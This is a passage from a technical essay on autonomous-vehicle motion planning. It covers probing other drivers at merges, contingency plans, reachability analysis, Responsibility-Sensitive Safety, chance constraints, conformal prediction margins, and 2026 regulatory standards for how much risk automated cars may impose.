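The first two improvements are statistically significant, and the last two are not. Nour and colleagues suggest that the fully automated cars already left safe gaps. The standard model for those cars also had a cooperation setting twice as high, so they already made room for one another.

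The estimated 35% reduction in conflicts assumes that both cars carry out the computed plan. A human driver would not be bound by that plan, and the study leaves traffic that mixes different kinds of vehicle to future work. The study also measured only safety, so it can't show whether the planner reduced needless waiting.

### The danger of counting on others to yield

The main objection to interaction-aware planning is that a car may count on a response that never comes. Fisac and colleagues found an example in their own simulations when they added a term, taken from Sadigh and colleagues' method, that estimates how each small change in the car's trajectory would change the driver's best response. A car that had merged safely from behind without the term now tried to enter the lane before passing the driver, and they collided. Fisac and colleagues concluded that treating the driver as a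 pure follower makes the car overconfident, so they left the term out.

In the merge table, if the driver yields with probability y, the car loses an average of 10,000(1 − y) seconds by merging and 4 + y seconds by waiting. Merging is better only if y is above 99.95%, or 1,999 drivers in 2,000. If about half of drivers are prosocial, knowing how drivers behave in general can't give the car that much confidence, so it needs evidence about this driver at this moment.

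Better modelling of a driver's goals is not always enough to predict how they will respond. A driver looking at a phone wants to avoid a collision as much as anyone else, but will keep the same speed because they have not seen the other car.

One response is to treat the driver's behavior as uncertain. Fisac and colleagues assume that the probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the driver and β is the planner's confidence that the driver acts on that value. If yielding is worth 5 units more to the driver than keeping speed, the probability that the driver yields is 99.3% at β = 1, 82% at β = 0.3 and 50% at β = 0. Lowering β restored some of the caution that game-theoretic planning had removed in their overtaking test, where the car overtook at β = 1 and stayed behind the driver when β was below 0.3.

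### Probing

The car can also probe another driver's intentions with a small, reversible movement before it commits itself. For example, it can edge towards a lane line and watch whether the driver behind makes room. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes cars that inched forward at intersections or nudged into lanes to find out whether others would let them through. Nobody had programmed those movements, which emerged when the planner could estimate a driver's goals from the driver's reactions.

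Sadigh and colleagues produced such behaviour by rewarding the car for information as well as progress:

reward = H(belief now) − H(belief after the next step) + λ × (reward for reaching the goal)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and λ sets how much progress counts. If the car assigns equal probability to a driver yielding or not yielding, H is 1 bit. If a nudge raises one of those probabilities to 95%, H falls to 0.29 bits and the nudge scores 0.71. A nudge scores nothing if every driver would respond to it in the same way.

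In the merge example, suppose half of drivers yield and a nudge carries a penalty of half a second. The car merges if the driver makes room, for a total penalty of 0.5 seconds, and otherwise waits, for a total of 4.5 seconds. The average penalty is 2.5 seconds, compared with 4.5 for waiting without a nudge and 5,000 for merging whether or not the driver yields.

This calculation assumes that the car always interprets the response correctly. If 1% of the drivers who don't intend to yield slow down anyway, perhaps because of traffic ahead, then about one in a hundred drivers who slow down is not making room. That is twenty times too many for the car to commit. Until the gap is open, the car should keep watching and must be able to back out.

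Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car that accelerates on a slip road to test how another driver reacts. They assume that drivers gradually adjust towards better choices but aren't perfectly rational. After each test, the planner compares the driver's reaction with the predicted one and revises its estimate of how aggressive the driver is.

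The tests used three kinds of traffic. In the first, the car accelerated after about two seconds, and half a second later an aggressive driver accelerated to close the gap. The car gave up that gap and merged in front of a more conservative driver further back. In the second, the first driver was conservative, and the car merged ahead of that driver instead. In the third, every driver was aggressive, and the car kept slowing down until it could merge.

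Over 100 runs of the first kind of traffic, the probing car had no collisions. A planner based on Nash equilibria also had none, one based on Stackelberg solutions had one, and a third game-theoretic planner had six. The front car on the main road finished at 9.1 m/s with the probing planner and at 7.9 to 8.8 m/s with the others. The researchers take this as a sign of smoother traffic, but the merging car is most likely to delay the drivers behind it. Even with no collisions in 100 runs, the true collision rate could be up to about 3%, which would be far too high. The simulated drivers also never changed lanes and had a fixed driving style, which makes them easier to predict than people.

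### Plans with several continuations

A contingency plan lets the car start moving before it knows what the driver will do. It has one first step and a separate continuation for each possible response. The planner minimises

cost of the first step + p₁ × cost of continuation 1 + p₂ × cost of continuation 2

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the driver yields and does not. The first step has to be safe in both cases, because the car takes it before it can tell which one is true. Each continuation has to be safe only in its own case.

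A planner that must choose a single trajectory for both cases has to wait, since merging is unsafe if the driver keeps speed. With a contingency plan, the car can match the traffic's speed and move up beside the gap, then either merge or drop back. According to Liu, Guo and colleagues, branch model predictive control plans over a tree of this kind, and its objective accounts for risk to balance performance against robustness.

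The plan must include the less likely continuation, in which the driver doesn't yield. If the planner drops it, or accepts an unsafe ending to it because it is unlikely, the car is again relying on the driver to cooperate. The planner should use the probabilities to decide how convenient to make each continuation, but both must satisfy the safety constraint.

The car must also start braking early enough to stop before the slip road ends. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s with 100 m of slip road left. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, so it has 2.5 seconds to watch the driver before it must merge or brake. If it will brake only at 2 m/s², it needs the whole 100 m and must decide at once. At 15 m/s, braking at 4 m/s², it has 4.8 seconds.

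### What a safe way out costs

Slowing from 20 to 15 m/s nearly doubles the time the car has to watch traffic, but it then joins faster traffic at a lower speed and needs a longer gap. Drivers behind it on the slip road also have to slow down. Relying on harder braking avoids that delay, but makes a rear-end collision more likely if the car has to stop. A car that stops at the end of the slip road must start from rest, so it needs an even longer gap.

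If the car reliably backs out, drivers also have an incentive to close the gap every time, just as pedestrians have an incentive to step out in front of a car that always yields. Probing does not remove this incentive, but it helps the car find the drivers who are willing to let it in.

The delay therefore depends on how many drivers make room. If half of them do, the car in the merge example is refused once on average before it gets in, and loses about 5 seconds. If one in ten does, the car is refused nine times on average and loses about 41 seconds, by which time it has probably run out of slip road. Even then, it does better than a planner that never tries to merge because it predicts nobody will make room.

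## Safety guarantees that rest on assumptions about others

A car that probes for a gap can estimate how likely a driver is to make room, but it can't prove that the driver will. No car in traffic can be safe against everything others might do, so engineers assume that other people will stay within certain limits and prove that the car is safe under that assumption.

### Worst-case reachability

A car that is still 10 m from a wall may already be going too fast to stop. Reachability analysis finds such states, including those in which the obstacle can move too. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) defines the backward-reachable tube as the set of all states in which

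some behaviour by the others leads to a collision within a time T, whatever the car does

*Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) models collision avoidance as a chase in which the human driver tries to hit the automated car. The analysis computes a set of states, called a tube, outside which the car can escape even such a driver. This calculation is too slow to repeat for every new scene, so Derajić trained neural networks on solutions computed in advance. A state that the analysis marks as safe is safe only if the robot and the obstacles move as modeled.

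A cruder method predicts everywhere a person could get to (the forward-reachable set) and keeps the robot out of all of it. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020) describes this as overly conservative because it ignores the robot's ability to react later. The size of the set also depends heavily on the assumed top speed. A presentation by the standards body IEEE (2022) lists measured pedestrian speeds from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction. At those speeds, a pedestrian covers 3 m or about 25 m in two seconds. A planner that allows for the higher speed has to keep clear of most of the street whenever anyone is standing on the pavement.

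The backward-reachable tube is smaller, but it still covers the road. Suppose an automated car and another car approach each other at 15 m/s on a two-lane road and will pass with 2 m between them. If the oncoming driver can swerve at 4 m/s², they can cross those 2 m in one second. The automated car cannot stop in that time, and stopping would not prevent the collision. Unless the automated car can leave the road, it is inside the tube every time it meets an oncoming car.

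*Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports a similar result for cars in a line. The automated car still had safe states with one hostile driver ahead, but none once a second was added behind it, because braking risked a collision with the car behind and not braking risked one with the car ahead.

Designers can shrink the region an automated vehicle must avoid by ruling out some behaviour by other road users. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a method by Althoff and colleagues that calculates where other road users could go, but excludes any movement that would make them solely responsible for a resulting crash. The calculation therefore ignores the possibility that an oncoming driver will swerve across the centre line, so the vehicle can use the two-lane road again.

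### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a whole set of driving rules on the idea of responsibility. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, formalises the legal duty to take reasonable care. It aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, which is weaker than ensuring that it is never in one. It has five rules:

- Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
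- Treat right of way as something others give you, and do not take it by force.
- Be careful where you cannot see well.
- Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

distance = v_r t + a t²/2 + (v_r + a t)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates at no more than a, and then it brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

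The results below are for two cars at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a = 2 m/s².

| Response time, t | Rear car's braking, b_min | Front car's hardest braking, b_max | Distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | No limit | 52 m | 3.5 s |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 41 m | 2.7 s |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 38 m | 2.5 s |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 15 m | 1.0 s |

The proof is the same for every row. The cars start at a safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must start braking within its response time and continue until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula gives exactly the room this takes, so the cars cannot collide in the meantime, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed with a computer-checked proof that cars travelling in line do not collide. The proof covers safety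 but not liveness. A car that has stopped too close to the one ahead must stay stopped until the distance is safe.

The assumed numbers determine how easily the car can keep its required gap in traffic. A gap of 38 m encourages other drivers to move into it. If one moves into the middle, the automated car has only about 17 m in front of it and must drop back by 21 m. At 2 m/s below the speed of traffic, this takes roughly ten seconds, and then another driver can move in. If the automated car needs only 15 m, a driver moving into the gap would have about 5 m in front and behind, so few will try.

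The same formula applies to lane changes, because the car must leave a safe distance for the driver behind. If that driver needs 38 m and the automated car needs 15 m in front, the gap in the next lane must be about 58 m long, including the car itself. If both need 15 m, 35 m is enough. The rule assumes only that the driver behind can brake in time, not that they are willing to let the car in. The car therefore doesn't have to guess the driver's intentions, as it would with interaction-aware planning, but it needs a longer gap.

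A shorter distance leaves less margin when an assumption is wrong. If the rear car follows 15 m behind and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the outcome depends on what the rear car does during its response time. It hits the front car at 21 km/h if it accelerates, as the formula allows, but stops 2 cm short if it holds a steady speed. The acceleration term therefore gives a car that isn't accelerating some protection when b_max is set too low.

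Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that these parameters trade soundness against usefulness. With no limit on b_max, the car treats every vehicle ahead as stationary, which prevents traffic from flowing normally. They argue that regulators should set the values, and that these could differ between robots and people and between dry and icy roads.

They also prove that if every car on a multi-lane road follows the rules, no two cars ever collide. The rules for sideways movement make this possible while still letting cars drive side by side. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are always too close lengthways, but the situation becomes dangerous only if they are also too close sideways. If one drifts towards the other, it has to stop drifting, but neither has to brake just because the other is beside it.

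The model's main weakness is that responsibility differs from total risk. Like liability claims, its guarantee leaves out the risk that needless braking creates, as long as the car brakes at less than b_max.

### What is reasonably foreseeable

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, sets out what developers have to assume about other road users. IEEE defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and happens at "a credible or measurable rate". The definition includes some rule-breaking. At an intersection, for example, developers have to consider drivers who ignore a signal or give up their right of way.

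For each of several common situations, the standard lists the quantities that need a limit. When one car follows another, the quantity is how hard the car ahead can brake. For a pedestrian near a crosswalk, the list includes how fast they walk, how quickly they can change direction and how long they take to respond. The presentation gives the limits as symbols without values. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose the values, and IEEE has approved an amendment to the original standard.

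The choice of values matters a great deal. In early 2022, according to IEEE, regulations contained only two assumptions of this kind. German rules allowed developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². United Nations rules for automated lane keeping treated any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. If a developer took 5 m/s² as the limit for the car ahead, the 41 m distance in the second row of the table would shrink to 30 m. Drivers do brake harder than that in emergencies, and 30 m would then be too short.

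The standard covers only the behaviour of others. According to IEEE's page for the working group, its scope excludes errors of perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car with correct assumptions about how pedestrians behave can still hit one if it mistakes that person for a signpost.

### Chance constraints

Planners write a probabilistic safety rule as a chance constraint:

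probability of a collision during the trip ≤ α

Once someone has chosen α, the planner must turn it into a limit for each step of the trip. The simplest method is to divide α by the number of steps, which works because the probability of at least one collision is never more than the sum of the collision probabilities at each step. If α is 10⁻⁴ and the trip has 200 steps, each step may have a collision probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷.

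Suppose the error in a pedestrian's predicted position, measured towards the robot, has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The table gives the margin that keeps the probability of a larger error below each limit. The Laplace distribution has the same standard deviation as the normal distribution but produces large errors more often.

| Limit per step | Margin, normal errors | Margin, Laplace errors |
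|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 m | 1.8 m |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 m | 2.3 m |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 m | 2.9 m |

Dividing the risk equally among the steps makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be, because the risks at nearby steps are not independent. If a step lasts a tenth of a second and a bad forecast typically lasts two seconds, the 200 steps contain only about ten independent chances of a collision, so a limit of 10⁻⁵ per step would be enough. The limit also depends on the step length, which the programmer chooses arbitrarily. Halving the step length would halve the limit and increase the margin, even with no change in the pedestrian.

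The guarantee assumes that the forecast assigns the right probability even to very rare errors. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution but the designer assumed a normal one, the robot keeps a margin of 1.5 m when it needs 2.9 m, and the true risk at each step is about a thousand times the intended limit. Ordinary testing will not reveal the mistake, since an event with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ occurs once in two million forecasts.

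### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors directly instead of guessing the shape of their distribution. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version in which an engineer records a number of runs and notes the largest prediction error in each. With 99 runs and a target of 90%, the engineer sorts the 99 errors and uses the 90th smallest as the margin. The largest error in a new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance, called the coverage, of being within the margin. Because each recorded error is the largest in its run, the margin covers the whole run, and the engineer doesn't need to divide the risk between steps.

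High coverage requires a lot of data. For 99.99% coverage, the engineer needs at least 9,999 runs, because with fewer the method returns an infinite margin. Experiments therefore tend to use targets of around 90%. That would be far too low if every miss were a collision, but misses usually aren't collisions, since a person can stray outside the margin and still be nowhere near the robot.

The shape of the margin affects how much room the robot has left. Pedestrians are often harder to predict in one direction than in another, and a circle large enough for the least predictable direction blocks more space than necessary in the others. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) replaced the circles with ellipses that stretch in the direction of recent errors. In simulated crowds whose movements differed from those in training,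 this reduced the blocked area by 60% and raised coverage by 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points. Fitting the margin to the errors can therefore remove some conservatism without reducing safety.

The coverage guarantee holds only if the new and recorded runs are exchangeable, meaning they are similar enough that their order carries no information. People may behave differently in heavier traffic, in poor visibility or in another country. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) says the guarantees "collapse" when this happens and proposes margins that allow for a difference between the recorded and new environments.

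### When the robot changes how people move

The robot's own behaviour can break the condition. An engineer measures how people move around the robot, sets a margin and installs it. The robot now drives differently, so people respond differently, and the recorded errors no longer match how people move. Measuring again gives a new margin, which changes the robot's behaviour again.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) found that the resulting error can go in either direction. They simulated vehicles that predicted and avoided one another on the way to their goals. Only one vehicle used a conformal margin in the two-vehicle tests, while all three did in the three-vehicle tests. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

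| Vehicles | Calibration | Predictions that missed (limit) | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No margin | – | 43% | 57% |
| Two | Once | 0.3% (15%) | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two | Repeated | 4.1% (15%) | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three | No margin | – | 35% | 24.5% |
| Three | Once | 40.4% (10%) | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three | Repeated | 7.1% (10%) | 0% | 97% |

With two vehicles, a margin calibrated once was far too large. The vehicle using it kept so far away that the other strayed less from its path and became easier to predict. The wide margin also sometimes caused deadlock. With three vehicles, each one swerved to keep its margin. They strayed more than three times as far from their paths as before, and four in ten predictions missed. An engineer who had tested only two vehicles would have concluded that the method was safe but slow.

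Repeating the calibration and retraining the predictor each time brought the misses within the limit in both cases. In the two-vehicle tests, it also produced three collisions in 200 runs, while the single calibration had produced none. That difference could be chance, but removing unused margin also removes the unplanned protection it provided.

Repeating the calibration works only if the margins settle. Suppose errors in predicting people's movements are 0.4 m when the robot has no margin, and grow by 0.5 m for each metre of margin. Successive calibrations then give margins of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 m, which level off at 0.8 m. If the errors grow by 1.2 m per metre instead, the margins are 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.1 m, and they keep growing until the robot cannot move. Binny and Dixit prove that the margins converge when the reaction is weaker than the change that caused it, as in the first example.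 In their three-vehicle tests, the margins from one version of the method seemed to settle after four rounds but began to change again in later rounds.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) also alternates between planning and calibration, in simulated crowds. It leaves for future work the cases where the margins allow no plan.

Until the margins settle, the robot is driving with one that may be wrong. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this by adding an allowance for people's reaction before each change:

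new margin = measured error + κ × (change in margin)

where κ is the most that people's errors can grow for each metre by which the margin changes. If the old margin is r and the measured error q is smaller, the new margin works out as (q + κr) / (1 + κ). In a simulation with a drone flying among five others, the first margin was 8 m, the measured error 1.31 m and κ 0.6. The next margin was therefore 3.8 m, and after five rounds it was about 1 m. A fixed margin would have stayed at 1.31 m, so the robust method ended up less conservative than the simple one.

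The drones never collided under any of the methods, probably because the other five had learned to avoid collisions themselves. A second simulation, with a car and a pedestrian who steps away from it, was more demanding. The target was 90% coverage. The robust margin settled at about 0.78, in the simulation's units of distance, and kept its coverage. Fixed margins of about 0.54 gave a faster route, but coverage fell almost to zero, because the pedestrian nearly always left the predicted area at some point in the run. (This is not a collision rate, since the pedestrian was usually moving out of the way.)

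The method needs a first margin that is known to be safe and a value of κ that is a true upper limit. The second requirement is hard to meet when the other agents are people. Someone deciding whether to cross in front of a car may change their mind because it slows down slightly, and their path then changes by several metres. No moderate value of κ covers a change that large. The proof that the margins converge also requires κ to be below one third, although they did converge in the drone simulation with κ at 0.6.

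*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies predictors of all kinds, including credit scores, that affect the people they describe. It uses L to measure how strongly behaviour changes when the predictor changes. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage for every population without sometimes giving an uninformative answer, which for a robot would be that the person could be anywhere. Two populations can respond almost identically to any given predictor, so a limited amount of data is not enough to distinguish them, yet they can drift to opposite extremes as engineers keep retraining it.

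When L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but it takes about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is four times as much at L = 0.5 and a hundred times as much at L = 0.9. This result is for the worst population that L allows, and a real crowd may be easier to predict. But it suggests that guarantees will need the least data where people barely react to the robot, and the most in the dense crowds and merging lanes where overly conservative robots get stuck.

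### Responding to a broken assumption

A robot can often detect that an assumption has failed, for example when the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed limit b_max. How it should respond depends on the guarantee.

| Guarantee | What has to be true | Who or what can break it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reachability | Others stay within the modelled speeds and accelerations | A person faster than the model allows | Slow down and widen the limits |
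| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Others follow the rules, and the car can brake at b_min | A driver who cuts in or brakes too hard, or an icy road | Evade if this endangers nobody else, then restore the distance. On ice, lower b_min |
| Chance constraint | The forecast is right about rare errors | A child who runs, or anyone else missing from the data | Use a worst-case limit for that person |
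| Conformal prediction | New runs resemble the recorded ones | A different crowd, or the robot's own new software | Return to the last margin that held, and recalibrate |
| Conformal prediction with an allowance for reactions | People's reactions stay below κ | A pedestrian who changes their mind about crossing | Return to the last margin that held, and raise κ |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the second response. If another car is breaking the rules, the automated car predicts that the other car will continue as it is, and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision and restores a safe distance without breaking the rules towards anyone else. If there is none, the automated car continues with its ordinary response and may be in a crash that it did not cause. Ruling out manoeuvres that break the rules towards others protects third parties, such as a cyclist in the next lane, but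 can put the car's own passengers at greater risk.

A failure of conformal prediction is harder to notice because some misses are expected. At 90% coverage, two misses in 20 runs are normal. Six or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so they are a good reason to stop relying on the margin. By the time a robot has this much evidence, someone has already been outside the predicted area in six runs.

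Another option, described in *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), is for the robot to enlarge its margin when a prediction misses and gradually shrink it when predictions hold. This doesn't require new runs to resemble old ones, so the guarantee still holds when people react to the robot. But it covers only the long-run average, so a robot could meet it by missing rarely in empty corridors and often in crowds. The average can also take a long time to settle. With the constant in the paper's formula set to 1, the proof still allows 11 percentage points of extra misses after a million steps, or about 28 hours at ten steps a second.

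CoCoNav also has a procedure for when no action meets the safety condition. The robot first plans a path on which entering someone's margin is costly but not forbidden. It then checks whether the path stays outside all the margins. If it does not, the robot checks a short list of alternatives, such as slowing down or braking while turning. If none of them passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action. The guarantee counts these occasions:

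share of steps too close to someone ≤ permitted miss rate + share with an undetected person + share with no certified action

plus the allowance that shrinks over time. If the three shares are 10%, 2% and 5%, the limit is 17%. Most guarantees simply do not apply when the robot has no safe action, which hides the problem. Here the problem raises the number that the designer has to report.

Checking the margins afterwards also reduces freezing. In a simulation with eight pedestrians walking towards the robot, a planner that treated its margins as strict limits took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and its success rate was zero because it kept running out of time. In another test, with eight pedestrians moving in all directions, leaving out the check saved two seconds out of 29 but brought the robot 4 cm closer to people on average. Even with the check, the robot had a collision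 in 20% of the runs in that setting. Guo and colleagues point out that the margins allow for errors in predicting where people will go, but not for errors in detecting where they are.

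## Setting an acceptable level of risk

A chance constraint needs a permitted probability of collision, and CoCoNav needs a permitted miss rate. Both methods calculate safety margins from these limits, but someone has to set the limits by deciding how much danger the public should accept so that the machine can reach its destination.

### Four standards

US vehicle-safety law aims to protect the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents". ISO 26262, an engineering standard for faults in car electronics, likewise defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Neither sets a numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. Companies make their own case for what is reasonable, and a regulator or court may disagree after a crash.

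British employers, railways and nuclear plants have to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If an extra sensor costs £1,000 and would prevent £800 worth of expected injuries, the operator has to fit it, because £1,000 is not grossly more than £800. If it would prevent only £20 worth, the operator can leave it out.

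A positive risk balance requires automated cars to cause less harm overall than the human driving they replace. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted this test in 2017. It compares automated cars with people as they really drive, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone.

The competent and careful driver is a higher benchmark because it excludes those people, but it is vague. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority defines such a driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

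### The rules in late 2026

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* combines two of these standards. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads in Great Britain to be safer than they would be without these vehicles.

The second aim, a positive risk balance for the whole country, may be harder to meet than it looks. Koopman told Zipper that civilised countries count road deaths per head, not per mile, and robotaxis are likely to increase driving. If automating every car in a town cut deaths per mile by 20% but led people to travel 30% further, total deaths would rise by 4%.

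For the first aim, the government proposed in June 2026 to settle for "equivalent". It argues in *Automated vehicles* that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would delay the safety benefits. When an earlier government proposed the same benchmark, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. One respondent to a later call for evidence warned that a higher standard could backfire, because human drivers might become more aggressive around cars that seemed too cautious.

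None of this has legal effect yet. The official text lists the relevant section of the Act as prospective, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before the government can authorise any vehicle. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

The newest United Nations rules also combine two standards, requiring automated driving to be free from unreasonable risk and its safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

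One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object. The other version covers countries including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must put it through its national process and may decline to adopt it.

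No US federal rule yet sets a level of risk for automated driving. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, plans tests of "behavioral competencies" and hopes to finish them within President Trump's current term. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". The agency scheduled its first request for comments for October 2026. Carter's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (2026) describes the equipment rules that the agency proposed late that month, but rules on lights and steering wheels don't address how cautiously a car should drive.

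Pass-or-fail tests will encourage excessive caution if they don't penalise a car for stopping. British driving examiners can mark a learner down for undue hesitation, and British agencies have adapted the examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The UK has also proposed guidance on a paragraph in the UN rules against unreasonable disruption to traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory documents. Under this guidance, a car could still join from a slip road or wait at an unprotected turn, even if other drivers had to adjust their speed. The guidance is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs expects a vote in March.

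### Adding up the risk at a junction

Whichever standard applies, a company should limit the total risk to everyone, including the risk its car causes by waiting. If it limits only the risk of its car hitting something, it will choose too wide a safety margin.

Take again the car that waits to join a road with one vehicle passing every two seconds. Suppose that its risk of a crash with main-road traffic is 4 per million merges if it accepts gaps of 3 seconds, 1 if it requires 5 seconds and 0.2 if it requires 8. Suppose also that each second of waiting adds 0.05 crashes per million merges, because drivers behind may run into the car or swerve around it. These risks are illustrative, since nobody has published measured ones. The total is

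total risk = risk while merging + 0.05 × mean wait

| Gap required | Mean wait | Crashes while merging | Crashes from waiting | Total | Total if waiting is ten times less dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 4 s | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 5 s | 17 s | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 8 s | 99 s | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.7 |

The crash figures are per million merges. The 5-second gap is the safest. A company that counted only the crashes that happen while merging would choose the 8-second gap, which leads to nearly three times as many crashes in total.

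If waiting is ten times less dangerous, perhaps because the car waits on a quiet side road, the 8-second gap is the safest of the three. It is the safest whenever each second of waiting adds less than about 0.01 crashes per million merges, and the 3-second gap is the safest when each second adds more than about 0.22. The estimate of 0.05 could therefore be wrong by a factor of four in either direction without changing which gap is safest.

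A very long gap is less useful when the car can require any length of gap. By the waiting formula, one more second of required gap adds e^(qT) − 1 seconds to the mean wait, which is 11 seconds at T = 5 and 54 at T = 8. If the merging risk falls smoothly between the three figures, the best gap is about 5 seconds under the original estimate of the danger of waiting, and only about 7 seconds if waiting is a tenth as dangerous.

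The table counts all crashes equally, but a side-on crash with main-road traffic usually does more harm than a bump from behind. If it does five times as much harm, the totals are equivalent to 20.2, 5.9 and 6.0 bumps from behind, so the two longer gaps are nearly equal. A real calculation would need to weight crashes by severity.

The same car can also meet one standard and fail another. Suppose average drivers have 6 crashes per million merges at this junction, counted in the same way, and careful drivers have 2. All three gaps satisfy a positive risk balance, including the 8-second gap, which is much too cautious. Only the 5-second gap matches a careful driver. It is also the only one that keeps risk as low as reasonably practicable, because changing a number in the software from 8 to 5 takes almost no effort.

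### Does it matter who hits whom?

A company might object that hitting someone is worse than getting hit. This broadly matches the law, since the driver behind usually pays for a rear-end crash. Many people also think it is worse to injure someone directly than to create a situation in which another person's mistake injures them. The two Law Commissions considered a similar standard, which would require an automated car to be as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. A car might well meet this standard even if it stopped for a plastic bag and got hit from behind.

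The objection is right about blame, but blame is a poor guide to how long a gap to require. A child in the back of the following car and a cyclist in the path of a driver who swerves have done nothing wrong, and their injuries are the same whoever is liable. The company can also foresee these crashes from its own records, and it chose the setting that makes them more likely.

The moral difference between hitting others and getting hit may still matter. We can account for it by giving each crash that waiting induces a weight w, relative to a crash while merging. The 5-second gap remains the best of the three for any w between about 0.2 and 4.5, so someone who thinks hitting others is up to about five times as bad as getting hit would make the same choice. If w is zero, the best policy is to wait forever.

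Regulators may not accept a weight of zero either. The engineering society SAE has proposed guidance for the UN rules that would require an explanation of the root cause of any collision involving an automated system during the manufacturer's road testing. If the system helped cause the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the problem. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, this requirement covers causing a collision in general, so it could apply to a collision caused by a needless stop.

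A more serious objection is that total risk doesn't reflect who gets hurt. A car that only minimised total risk might drive at one pedestrian to avoid a pile-up behind it. Total risk is therefore suitable only for choosing among actions that stay within certain fixed limits.

### Fixed limits and adjustable tolerances

A fixed limit is a rule the car may not break for any gain in speed, comfort or average safety. The clearest candidates are limits on how the car behaves around people in its path, road works and emergency scenes. A mistake there can kill someone who has no way to protect themselves, and the car's predictions are least reliable because nobody is behaving as usual. Such scenes also make up a small part of most journeys, so extra caution in them adds little travel time. Regulators are already concerned about all of these, and about school buses, which Waymo's cars have repeatedly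 failed to stop for.

A fixed limit does not have to require a car to stop. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports the US Department of Transportation's statement that an automated vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". Morrison told Claims Journal that emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive robotaxis away. The UK's proposed guidance on the UN rules lists "move out of way" among the instructions a car may receive, along with pulling over and stopping after a collision. The guidance would let manufacturers meet the requirement through remote staff or by letting the officer drive the car.

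Everything that does not protect a fixed limit is a tolerance, which engineers may adjust to reduce total risk.

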